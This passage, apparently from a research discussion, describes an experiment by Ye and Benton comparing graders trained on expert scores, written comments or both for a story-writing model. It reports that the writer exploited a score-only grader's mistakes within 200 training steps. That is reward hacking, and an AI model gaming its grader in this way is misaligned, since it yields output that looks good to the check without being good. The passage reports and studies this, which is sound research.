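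Only the first row of the table tests a writer with fixed weights, and even that writer never received comments on a draft it could then revise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about teaching a lasting standard of quality than about correcting one answer. For that purpose, the written comments mattered as well as the scores. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in their largest run, the story writer began to exploit the grader's mistakes within 200 training steps. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both.
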